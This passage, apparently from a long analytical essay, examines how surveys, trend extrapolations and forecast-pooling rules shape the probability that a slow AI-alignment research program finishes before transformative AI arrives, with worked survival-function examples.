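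Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found two problems with this. A two-parameter curve can match two answers exactly but generally not three, so the fit often changes what the respondent said. Minimising squared error can also concentrate the error in one answer. When the gamma curve fit poorly, it tended to match two answers closely and miss the third by a lot, and in the worst fits the missed answer was always the 10% or 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. For a research program due to finish in year 150, that cuts the chance of finishing in time from 10% to 0.02%.

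The squared error barely registers this. Fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% costs (0.0998)², or about 0.01, the same as fitting 60% to a stated 50%. Adamczewski recommends log loss, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

Compared with a perfect fit, the tail miss at 90% adds 0.527 to the log loss, about 26 times the 0.020 added by the miss at 50%.

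Yet none of this changed the survey's average curve much. Adamczewski tried log loss, Weibull curves, a generalised gamma with an extra parameter, and flexible curves that pass through all three answers. The method of combining respondents' answers mattered far more. Adamczewski suggests that the curve family made little difference because most of the individual fits were acceptable, but doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small.

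The family can still matter. The result is about an average over hundreds of people, many of whom gave answers about dates 40 or more years away, so it is little reassurance to someone extending one person's forecast decades past the last stated date.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The wording of the questions affected the forecasts much more than the curve did. AI Impacts asked half the respondents when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely it would be within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the first group's combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

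The answers show the same thing before any curve is fitted. The median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years among people asked for years, while the median answer at 20 years was 30% among people asked for probabilities. A 20-year program starting at the time of the survey would have had a 50% chance of finishing in time according to the first group and a 70% chance according to the second.

The effect can be just as large for late dates. Respondents who were asked for the chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073 gave a median of 90%. But at least 85% of those asked for the year when that chance would reach 90% gave a year before 2073.

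Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, and the preprint gave the two equal weight. For valuing slow research, it would help to ask both ways. If a program would finish in 25 years, a forecaster can state a probability for year 25 as well as a 90% date. If the two answers don't fit on one plausible curve, the forecaster can revise them, which is better than having an analyst reconcile them with a formula.

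### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In every survey round, including 2023, the 50% dates for this milestone and for the automation of every task were more than 60 years apart.

| Survey | Every task: 10% date | Every task: 50% date | Every occupation: 10% date | Every occupation: 50% date |
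|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Jobs that people would want humans to keep doing probably don't explain the 69-year gap between the 2047 and 2116 medians. In both versions of the question, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they note other differences between the versions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question followed several about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through examples may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption.

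The two wording effects can add up. Among people asked when AI would have a 90% chance of doing every task, the median answer was in 50 years. Among people asked for the probability that AI could do every occupation within 50 years, the median answer was 10%. S(50) is therefore 10% with the first wording and 90% with the second, so a 50-year program would be worth nine times as much with the second, a far larger difference than the choice between a gamma and a Weibull curve makes.

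### When the answer is "never" or "not this century"

The standard curves all eventually approach a probability of 100%, so if a forecaster thinks transformative AI might never arrive, the analyst has to set aside the probability of "never" before fitting the curve.

Suppose the forecaster who gave 50% by year 8 and 90% by year 30 adds that there is a 5% chance it never happens. Dividing the two stated probabilities by 0.95 gives the chances conditional on eventual arrival, 52.6% by year 8 and 94.7% by year 30. Call the survival function of a curve fitted to those numbers C(t). The full survival function is then

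S(t) = 0.05 + 0.95 × C(t).

Including a 5% chance of "never" raises S(60) for the Weibull from 0.013 to 0.052, and gives 0.057 for the lognormal and 0.062 for the log-logistic. At year 60, including that chance therefore matters more than the choice among the three families. At year 20, S falls slightly, to between 0.16 and 0.19, because the curve has to drop faster to pass through the same two answers.

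The researcher survey handled such answers less carefully. If someone wrote "never" for the year of a given probability, the analysts replaced it with 100 million years in 2023 and with the latest year anyone else had given in 2022. Suppose a respondent gives 10% by year 20 and 50% by year 60 but says the chance will never reach 90%. A gamma curve through the first two answers reaches practically 100% long before year 100 million, so it misses the third by only 10 percentage points, a squared error of 0.01. The fit therefore looks close even though the curve leaves out the respondent's chance of "never".

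When more respondents doubt that a milestone will ever be reached, the average curve has a very long tail. Adamczewski calculates that, with the original method, the 2023 forecast for automating every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Most respondents' curves are close to 100% by 2500, but a minority's are still low enough to hold the average down, so the date isn't useful as a forecast of what will happen in the 29th century.

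Valuing research also requires treating "never" differently from "late." If transformative AI never arrives, a program that finishes has met its deadline but has no such AI to align. The program's value should then be V × (S(r) − the chance of never), at least if the research has no other use. Forecasters who say "not this century" usually don't separate late arrival from no arrival.

### Converting the 2026 panel's answers

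The LEAP expert panel's AGI forecast from April and May 2026 needs this kind of conversion. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the dates by which AGI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving, but these chances assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives rough unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% for the same dates.

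| Date | If AGI comes before 2100 | Unconditional | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

A 20-year program starting now would finish at the end of 2046, seven years into the 11-year gap between the first two dates. On a straight line between them, the chance of arrival by then is 20% + (7/11) × 20%, or about 33%, so S is about 0.67. Someone who overlooked the condition and used the conditional numbers would get 0.59. The error is larger for longer programs. For one that finishes in 2065, they would get 0.25 instead of 0.40.

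The 0.67 includes all of the panel's 20% for "not before 2100". If half of that meant "never", the 20-year program would be worth 57% of V instead of 67%. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80% before 2100 but had a median date of 2047, so their S at the end of 2046 is only slightly above 0.60.

Multiplying the medians is an approximation, because the 80% and the 2050 date may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give chances of 95%, 80% and 40% that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, they give chances of 70%, 50% and 20%, respectively, that it arrives by 2050. Their unconditional chances for 2050 are then 66.5%, 40% and 8%, and the median, 40%, equals the product of the two medians, 80% and 50%. If the conditional chances are instead 20%, 70% and 50%, the two medians are the same, but the unconditional chances are 19%, 56%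 and 20%, with a median of only 20%.

People who are more confident of AGI this century probably tend to expect it sooner, so the real figure for 2050 may well be close to 40%. Multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median would check this.

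## Comparing one peak, two peaks and a long right tail

When a forecaster's stated dates end before a research program would finish, the rest of the curve depends on how they expect AI development to go. Someone who extrapolates a trend to a threshold will usually draw one peak and a thin tail. Someone who expects AI either during the current boom or after a much later breakthrough will draw two peaks, and someone who doesn't know how much work remains will draw a long right tail. Even if all three forecasts have a median of 8 years, a 20-year program's chance of finishing in time can be 1% with one peak, 35% with two peaks and 18% with a long right tail.

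### Extrapolating a trend to a threshold

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (last updated October 2026), Benjamin Todd extrapolates two trends. The leading AI companies have annualized revenue of about $100 billion, and Todd thinks that systems earning $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI. Revenue has more than tripled each year since 2022. It would reach $10 trillion in 4.2 years if it tripled annually, or in 2.7 years at the 5.5-fold annual growth rate seen so far in 2026.

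The other trend is the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR measures by the time a skilled human would need. In September 2026, models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and that length has recently doubled about every four months. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings away, so models would reach it around August 2028 if the trend continues.

The choice of threshold affects this date surprisingly little. On a steady trend,

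years to go = log₂(threshold / current level) × doubling time in years.

Requiring tasks ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months, and requiring tasks a thousand times as long adds 40 months. A forecaster would have to misjudge the threshold by 60 doublings, a factor of about a billion billion, to be wrong by 20 years. Someone who trusts the trend can therefore be very unsure what AI needs to be able to do and still give almost no chance to arrival after 2046.

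Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has applied the same method to computing power, or "compute". Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines an estimate of the compute that transformative AI would need with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the supply and cost of compute. With default settings, the model gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

The tail is thin only if the doubling time stays short. If it were seven months, as it was before 2024, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in 3.4 years instead of 1.9, a difference that hardly matters for slow research. If it were five years, reaching that point would take 29 years.

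### Growth that can't last much past 2030

AI progress needs more compute and more researchers, and Todd argues that neither can keep growing at recent rates. The total compute available for AI now triples each year. It has grown faster than total chip production because AI chips have taken a growing share of the most advanced factories' output, but that share is already about half. Once it nears 100%, further growth requires new factories and more of the lithography machines that print chips, which all come from one company, ASML. Todd thinks ASML at full capacity might raise world chip production by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute grows by about 56% a year, which Todd rounds down to 50%.

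The supply of researchers has limits too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the industry can repeat that growth only a few times before it runs out of talented people. If growth in both inputs slows dramatically, 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, put it more bluntly in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025): "It's either this decade or bust." The compute used to train the best models was growing more than fourfold a year, and Patel expected that to end by 2030 because of limits on chips, power and the share of GDP that could go to training. Progress would then have to come mainly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have made the easier discoveries.

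Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates how much growth in training compute would slow if budgets stopped rising. The compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies kept spending more on them. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and Nesov doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had already crossed major capability thresholds. Without rising budgets, compute grows only as fast as its price falls, about 1.4-fold a year. Between 2022 and 2028, compute would grow by a factor of 3.55⁶, or about 2,000. At the slower rate, the next factor of 2,000 would take ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 years, until about 2050.

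Some commenters on the post expected a milder slowdown. One estimated long-run growth at 1.56-fold a year, which would cut the 22.6 years to about 17. Another thought that even if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't obviously slow until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn how to use the compute they already have.

The budget limit also looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Todd notes that if current trends continue, AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars in one to three years, which would make much larger systems affordable. The limits on chip production are harder to overcome with money, at least quickly.

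*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's report for Google DeepMind, argues that scaling can continue until the end of the decade. It examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no compelling reason for growth to stop before then. On that path, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of the report, on clusters costing about $200 billion. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a break in the trend are a change in investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how companies develop AI. A shift such as the automation of AI research could speed progress up.

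Epoch's figures are compatible with a slowdown soon after 2030. Training compute was growing 4- to 5-fold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips was growing 2.3-fold. Training could outgrow the stock because a single frontier training run used only about 2.5% of it. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.3-fold, that share would reach 100% in about five and a half years. The leading companies face a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top developers together probably used less than half. They can grow faster than the chip supply for a few more years by taking a larger share.

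The slowdown is likely to be gradual, partly because bigger projects take longer to build. An AI company can rent chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one or two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Growth has already fallen from its peak. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in October 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

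### Do these writers expect a second peak?

None of the three writers seems to have a forecast with two peaks, although "soon or much later" sounds like one. Patel immediately qualified "bust" to mean a lower probability per year. He also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", and a lognormal distribution has a single peak. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, which is past the end of the decade.

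Todd's very rough estimate is 40% for a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% for a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades in which the world looks fairly normal. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029 and the medium one covers 2030 to 2035, the probability of arrival averages about 13 percentage points a year in the first period and 5 in the second. The medium scenario covers the years in which a forecast with two peaks would dip. For a second peak, the probability per year would have to rise again after 2035, and Todd gives no reason to expect this. He expects the yearly chance to fall substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, and progress to slow gradually.

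Nesov thinks the wait could last decades if AI doesn't arrive during the current expansion. But compute that grows at a steady 1.4-fold a year gives no reason to expect a later surge, and Nesov's yearly probabilities fall in the 2030s and don't rise again.

For a second peak, the yearly chance of arrival also has to rise fast enough to offset the shrinking chance of reaching each year without transformative AI. The probability of arrival in a particular year is the product of these two chances. If the yearly chance is 5% in one year, it must exceed 5% / 0.95, or about 5.26%, in the next for that next year to hold more of the total probability.

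The need for a new idea doesn't produce that rise by itself. If somebody has a 3% chance of finding the idea in each year that it's still missing, each later year is less likely to be the one in which it's found. For an individual forecast to have a second peak, late arrivals have to cluster around some date, perhaps because a long moratorium expires or because a new field of research takes about a generation to mature. A forecaster who has a reason to expect this should draw the second peak, but the arguments about compute support only the drop after the first. A group's combined forecast can also have two peaks when no member's forecast does.

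### Not knowing how much work remains

A forecast can have a long right tail without assuming a breakthrough on any particular date. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI says it is unclear how much more scaling AGI would take, whether it also needs major algorithmic advances, and whether those could happen by 2030.

Wiblin gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible, and most of them are also about the size of the problem. First, nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help. Second, current models may lack some essential ability, such as learning from only a few examples, that is very hard to train with existing methods. Third, companies train models on coding and similar work where a computer can check the answers, and it's unclear how much that helps with messier work. Fourth, fully automated AI research might be only about twice as fast if limited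 compute holds it back.

One of Wiblin's examples of messy work is an AI running a café in Stockholm. The AI dealt with Swedish bureaucracy and managed two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook. After two months, $2,000 of the original $18,000 remained. Wiblin thinks models are improving at such work, but he knows of no test that shows whether their performance on it is catching up with their performance on clean, well-specified tasks. That leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how far away transformative AI is.

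The time to transformative AI is the progress still needed divided by the speed of progress. A forecaster who is unsure of each by a large factor tends to end up with a lognormal distribution. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and if many independent factors contribute to the uncertainty, the logarithm of the time is roughly normal. Suppose the remaining progress and its speed are independent, and their natural logarithms have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. The standard deviation for the logarithm of the time is then √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. With a median of 8 years, this leaves a 16% chance that transformative AI takes more than 22 years.

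The trend extrapolation avoided this by measuring the remaining progress in doublings, on the assumption that about six were left. Someone who thinks there could be 6 or 60, or that task length is the wrong measure, can't use the extrapolation to rule out late arrival.

Forecasters should also allow for the chance that their whole approach is wrong. Toby Ord makes a version of this argument in *Broad Timelines*. Many well-informed people disagree about timelines, and a forecaster who gives a narrow forecast treats it as very unlikely that some of them understand the question better, when about half the time they do.

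Even a little doubt of this kind can greatly raise the estimated value of slow research. Suppose a forecaster's thin-tailed forecast has a median of 8 years and an S(20) of 1.3%. She then allows a 10% chance that her approach is wrong, in which case transformative AI has only a 2% chance of arriving each year. Her median moves by less than half a year, but S(20) rises to 0.9 × 1.3% + 0.1 × 66.8%, or 7.9%. A 20-year program is now worth six times as much to her.

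### Three forecasts with a median of 8 years

The effect of shape is easiest to see when the median stays fixed. These three forecasts all give even odds of arrival within 8 years:

- Thin tail: a Weibull distribution with shape 2, so S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/8)²). The yearly chance keeps rising for as long as AI fails to arrive.
- Long tail: a lognormal with a median of 8 years and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm of the arrival time (its "sigma").
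- Two peaks: a 55% chance of an early arrival, with a Weibull distribution of shape 2 and a median of 4.3 years, and a 45% chance of a late one, with a lognormal of median 25 years and sigma 0.3.

| Forecast | S(10) | S(20) | S(30) | S(40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 0.34 | 0.013 | 0.00006 | 0.00000003 |
| Long tail | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.093 | 0.054 |
| Two peaks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.026 |

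The largest value is less than 1.5 times the smallest at 10 years, but 26 times the smallest at 20 years.

Under the thin-tailed forecast, the chance that transformative AI arrives in the following year rises from 17% after 8 years without it to 36% after 20. This is odd, because after 20 years most people would suspect that something was wrong with the extrapolation. The near-zero values for slow programs are valid only for a forecaster who would keep trusting the trend through decades without transformative AI.

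The two-peaked forecast gives the best chance to a 20-year program but falls behind the long-tailed one at 40 years, because its second peak comes around year 23. By year 20, almost all the early arrivals would have happened, but 77% of the late ones would still be to come, so S(20) is 0.45 × 0.77, or 0.35. By year 40, only about 6% of the late arrivals remain, and S(40) is 0.45 × 0.059, or 0.026. The long-tailed forecast, a lognormal, has no second cluster, so its S falls more slowly in those years, and the two curves cross at about year 33.

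A slow research program benefits from a second peak only if it finishes before most of that peak has passed. Moving the second peak greatly changes the value of slow research but barely moves the overall median.

| Median of the late arrivals | Overall median | S(20) | S(40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 7.8 years | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| 25 years | 8.0 years | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 40 years | 8.0 years | 0.45 | 0.23 |

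With late arrivals centred on year 15, even the 20-year program does worse than under the long-tailed forecast. So "soon or much later" isn't precise enough to value a slow program unless the forecaster specifies how much later, and the arguments about compute don't provide a date.

In a forecast closer to what Todd and Patel describe, the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving drops and then stays low. Suppose the chance is 11.3% in each of the next five years and 3% in every later year. The median is again about 8 years. S(20) is 0.887⁵ × 0.97¹⁵, or 0.35, the same as with two peaks. But S(40) is 0.19, about seven times as high as with two peaks and more than three times the lognormal's value.

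The 3% is only an illustration. If the annual chance is 5% in the later years, and 10.2% in the first five to keep the median at 8, S(20) falls to 0.27 and S(40) to 0.097. This S(40) is still well above that of the two-peaked forecast. Drawing a second peak when the argument supports only a drop in the annual chance can make a 40-year program look several times less valuable than it should.

### The cost of waiting six years

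Suppose a funder could start a 20-year program now or in six years. Starting now gives it a chance of S(20) of finishing in time, and starting later gives it S(26). The share of its value lost by waiting is

1 − S(26) / S(20).

- Under the thin-tailed forecast, the chance falls from 1.3% to 0.07%, a loss of 95%.
- Under the long-tailed forecast, it falls from 18.0% to 11.9%, a loss of 34%.
- Under the two-peaked forecast, it falls from 34.7% to 20.2%, a loss of 42%.

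The 95% loss is not the strongest argument for starting immediately, because the program had little value to lose. Waiting reduces the program's value by 1.2% of V under the thin-tailed forecast, 6% under the long-tailed one and 15% under the two-peaked one. A funder comparing this program with other uses of the money should look at these absolute losses. The loss is largest with two peaks because the second peak is at its height between years 20 and 26.

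The percentage loss also depends on how long the program takes:

| Program length | Thin tail | Long tail | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82% | 41% | 9% |
| 20 years | 95% | 34% | 42% |
| 40 years | over 99% | 25% | 64% |

With two peaks, waiting six years barely lowers the value of a 10-year program, because its finish moves from year 10 to year 16 and AI is unlikely to arrive between those years. This result depends heavily on the timing of the second peak. A forecaster who is wrong about when it begins could wait through the supposed lull and then run out of time. Under the forecast with a falling yearly chance, waiting six years lowers the value of any of these programs by 17%, because each extra year carries the same 3% risk that AI arrives, given that it hasn't already.

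All of these figures are based on the assumption that the program takes just as long if it starts later. If AI tools improved enough during a six-year delay to shorten the program from 20 years to 14, it would still finish in year 20, and nothing would be lost by waiting.

### After six years without transformative AI

The period that 80,000 Hours calls the "moment of truth" ends six years from now, at the end of 2032. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, someone with the two-peaked forecast should use Bayes' rule to increase the weight on the late peak.

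- The early arrivals started with a weight of 55%, and 25.9% of them would take longer than six years. Multiplying gives 0.143.
- The late arrivals started with 45%, and practically all of them would take longer than six years, which leaves 0.450.
- The new weight on the late peak is 0.450 / (0.450 + 0.143), or about 76%.

After ten years without transformative AI, the weight would be 97%.

This makes a program already under way much more promising. A 20-year program started now would have 14 years left in 2032, and its chance of finishing in time would then be S(20) / S(6). A new 20-year program started in 2032 would have a chance of S(26) / S(6).

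| Forecast | Started now, as estimated now | Started now, as estimated in 2032 | New program in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Long tail | 18% | 29% | 19% |
| Two peaks | 35% | 59% | 34% |
| Falling yearly chance | 35% | 65% | 54% |

With two peaks, a program started in 2032 would look about as promising then as one started today looks now, 34% against 35%. Waiting would still lower the odds, because the 34% applies only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2032. That has a 59% chance, and multiplying the two gives the 20% calculated earlier. Even if AI hasn't arrived by 2032, a program started six years earlier would have a 59% chance, compared with 34% for the new one.

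The forecasts diverge further as time passes. After 20 years without transformative AI, a new 20-year program would have a 30% chance of finishing in time under the long-tailed forecast but only 8% under the two-peaked one, because most of the second peak would still be ahead and AI would probably arrive before the program finished. Someone who holds the long-tailed forecast would take each decade without transformative AI as a sign that the problem is hard, while someone who holds the two-peaked forecast would do so at first and then start to expect AI again.

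The 76% also assumes that people learn nothing by 2032 except that transformative AI hasn't arrived. In practice, they will learn much more. Suppose AI had by then automated most research tasks and was still improving quickly, and that this was three times as likely on a delayed early path as on the late path. The weight on the late peak would then be about 51%, barely higher than today. A collapse in AI investment could instead push that weight well above 76%.

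Six years without an arrival would provide almost no evidence about when the late peak comes. Nearly all of that peak lies more than six years away whether its median is 15, 25 or 40 years from now, so its weight rises to about 76% in each case. But a 20-year program started in 2032 would have a 2.5% chance of finishing in time if the median is 15 years from now, 34% if it is 25 and 70% if it is 40.

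## Combining forecasters and what it does to the tail

Disagreement between forecasters can give a group's forecast two peaks even if each member's forecast has only one. Suppose one forecaster expects transformative AI in about 3 years and another expects it in about 24. A funder who trusts them equally has to choose a rule for combining their survival functions into one. For a 60-year program, the common rules give chances of finishing before transformative AI arrives that differ by a factor of almost 50.

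To compare the rules, suppose both forecasts are lognormal with a sigma of 0.7. The early forecast has a median of 3 years and the late forecast has a median of 24, so S(20) is 0.003 for the early one and 0.60 for the late one.

### Five ways to combine forecasts

- Linear pool: average the probabilities for each date. S(20) is (0.003 + 0.603) / 2, or 0.30. This is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the forecasters has the correct model and that each is equally likely to be the one.
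- Quantile averaging: average the dates for each probability. The 50% dates average to 13.5 years and the other dates scale in the same way, so the result is a lognormal with a median of 13.5 years and a sigma of 0.7. S(20) is 0.29. Most forecasters publish dates, and this rule can average them without any assumption about the rest of the curve.
- Averaging the logarithms of the dates: the median becomes √(3 × 24), or 8.5 years, and S(20) is 0.11. The rule treats the step from 3 years to 6 as equal to the step from 12 to 24. That makes sense if forecasters are mainly unsure about ratios, such as the work remaining divided by the speed of progress.
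- Geometric mean of odds: convert each forecaster's S(t) to odds, S / (1 − S), multiply the odds, take the nth root for n forecasters, and convert back. At year 20 the odds are 0.0034 and 1.52, their geometric mean is 0.072, and S(20) is 0.07. This rule gives more influence to people who are very confident.
- Median forecaster: rank everyone's S(t) at each date and take the middle value. A group of two has no middle member, so add a third forecaster with a median of 10 years and the same sigma. The group's S(20) is then 0.16 and its S(60) is 0.005, however extreme the other two become.

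| Forecast | Median | S(10) | S(20) | S(40) | S(60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 3 years | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Late forecaster | 24 years | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.095 |
| Linear pool | 8.5 years | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| Quantile averaging | 13.5 years | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.060 | 0.017 |
| Averaging log dates | 8.5 years | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.5 years | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

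Three of the combined forecasts have the same median, so a funder who saw only the medians couldn't tell that the choice between them matters. Quantile averaging gives a 10-year program the best chance, but it gives a 60-year program only about a third of the chance that the linear pool does.

### A program's value is an average over forecasters

Under the linear pool, it makes no difference whether a funder combines the forecasts first or values the program under each forecast and then averages the values. If forecaster i has weight wᵢ and survival function Sᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then

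value = V × Σ wᵢSᵢ(r)
= Σ wᵢ × (V × Sᵢ(r)).

If the maturation time is uncertain, the same two lines hold after averaging over it, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The value of a slow program comes mostly from the forecasters who think it is likely to finish in time. In the example, the late forecast supplies more than 99% of the value of a 20-year program. Moving the early forecaster's median from 3 years to 4 would raise the pooled S(20) only from 30.3% to 30.7%, while lowering the late forecaster's S(20) from 60% to 30% would cut the program's value by about half.

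Even in a larger group, one forecaster can account for most of the pooled probability. If nine forecasters give a program a 1% chance of finishing in time and a tenth gives it 50%, the average is 5.9%, and 85% of that comes from the tenth forecaster.

Whether that is a flaw depends on why the tenth forecaster disagrees. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post defending the linear pool, gave an example on each side. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which is absurd. In the other example, the question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Someone who sees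 only the probabilities can't tell the two cases apart.

### When the pool has two peaks

The linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities for each year. If most of the early forecast's probability falls before most of the late one's, the average dips between them. Quantile averaging produces no dip here, because it moves the whole curve to a date in between. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, illustrate this with two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. Averaging the probabilities gives two peaks, while averaging the quantiles gives one.

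On a logarithmic time axis, the two lognormal forecasts are also almost exactly three standard deviations apart, and their pool has two clear peaks. Plotted by calendar year, the pool has only one peak, followed by a long, slow decline. The probability of arrival is about 12% a year around year 2, 2.1% in year 9 and 1.6% in year 16. The late forecast is spread over so many years that its probability rises too slowly to offset the early forecast's decline. With narrower forecasts, the second peak also appears when the pool is plotted by calendar year. If both sigmas were 0.5, the probability would fall from 15% a year around year 2 to 1.0% around year 9, then climb to 1.9% around year 19.

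A second peak of this kind means that the forecasters disagree, not that any of them expects a lull. The weights in a linear pool have to change as evidence comes in about who was closer, even if the forecasters stay the same. The early forecaster gave a 4% chance of no arrival within 10 years and the late one gave 89%. If 10 years pass without transformative AI, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the late forecaster from 50% to 95%, and a 20-year program that started now would then have a 65% chance of finishing in time. A funder who gave the same two forecasters equal weight again in year 10 would put that chance at 38%.

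### Why the latest forecaster dominates in the long run

The economist Weitzman (1998) used the same arithmetic in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* to value a payoff centuries away when future interest rates are unknown. He averaged the discount factors (today's value of a dollar paid in year t) rather than the rates. As t grows, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate that has any chance of being correct.

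For slow research, the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives acts as the interest rate, and S(t) as the discount factor. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of arrival in each year and another gives 2%. With equal weights, the pooled chance of arrival in the coming year is 11%. If AI hasn't arrived after 10 years, the pooled chance for the following year is 4.1%, and after 20 years it is 2.3%.

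At any date, the effective rate is a weighted average of the possible rates, where each rate's weight is its initial probability times its discount factor at that date. The discount factor of any higher rate shrinks exponentially relative to that of the lowest rate, so the lowest rate eventually has nearly all the weight.

Averaging the two yearly chances first, and applying the resulting 11% to every year, gives an S(20) of 0.10 instead of 0.34. The error is proportionally much larger at 60 years, 0.0009 instead of 0.15. But the result describes the long run, and when forecasters nearly agree, the lower yearly chance can take a very long time to dominate the pooled S(t). If the two chances were 6% and 4%, the lower one would supply only 60% of the pooled S(20), and averaging the rates first would barely change the answer.

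Other economists have disputed Weitzman's reasoning. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, argues that it relies on the arbitrary assumption that people should invest in any project with a positive expected net present value when the return on capital is uncertain. That objection has little force for research deadlines, because S(t) is a probability, and averaging probabilities over the forecasters who might be right is ordinary probability theory.

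Weitzman also assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on which interest rate turns out to be correct. Using the linear pool requires a similar assumption, that finishing in time is worth the same V whether the early or the late forecaster is right.

Weitzman also concluded that long-term environmental policy should favor what would be best if discount rates turn out to be low. By the same logic, people designing a 40-year research program should plan for the world that the late forecasters expect, because the program has a chance to matter there.

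### Is the linear pool too wide?

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, one in ten events should arrive after its stated 90% date. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved that when different forecasters each have about the right spread, their linear pool has too much spread.

Averaging two calibrated forecasts can make a late arrival look much more likely than it is. Suppose the arrival date is the sum of two independent unknowns, and each forecaster knows one of them. Both forecasters are calibrated, so AI arrives after each one's 90% date 10% of the time. It arrives after the pool's 90% date only if it is very late by both forecasters' standards. Each forecaster's probability that AI would have arrived by the actual date is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two probabilities are independent.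 The chance that their average exceeds 0.9 is therefore ½ × 0.2², or 2%. The pool puts this chance at 10%, so a slow program due at its 90% date would look five times as likely to finish in time as it really was.

Quantile averaging reduces this excess width. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that it always gives the same mean as the linear pool but a lower variance. For the two lognormal forecasters, both rules give a mean of 17.2 years, but the standard deviation is 22 years under the linear pool and 14 under quantile averaging. Quantile averaging was also more accurate than the linear pool on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation.

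If the individual forecasts are too narrow, though, the linear pool's extra width helps. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the pool has worked well in practice. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) found that experts' forecasts are often too narrow. The paper covers 49 studies in which 530 experts also answered questions whose answers the researchers knew. Only 26% of the experts passed a standard statistical test of accuracy. Quantile averages failed the same test in 28 of the 49 studies, while equal-weight linear pools failed in 2.

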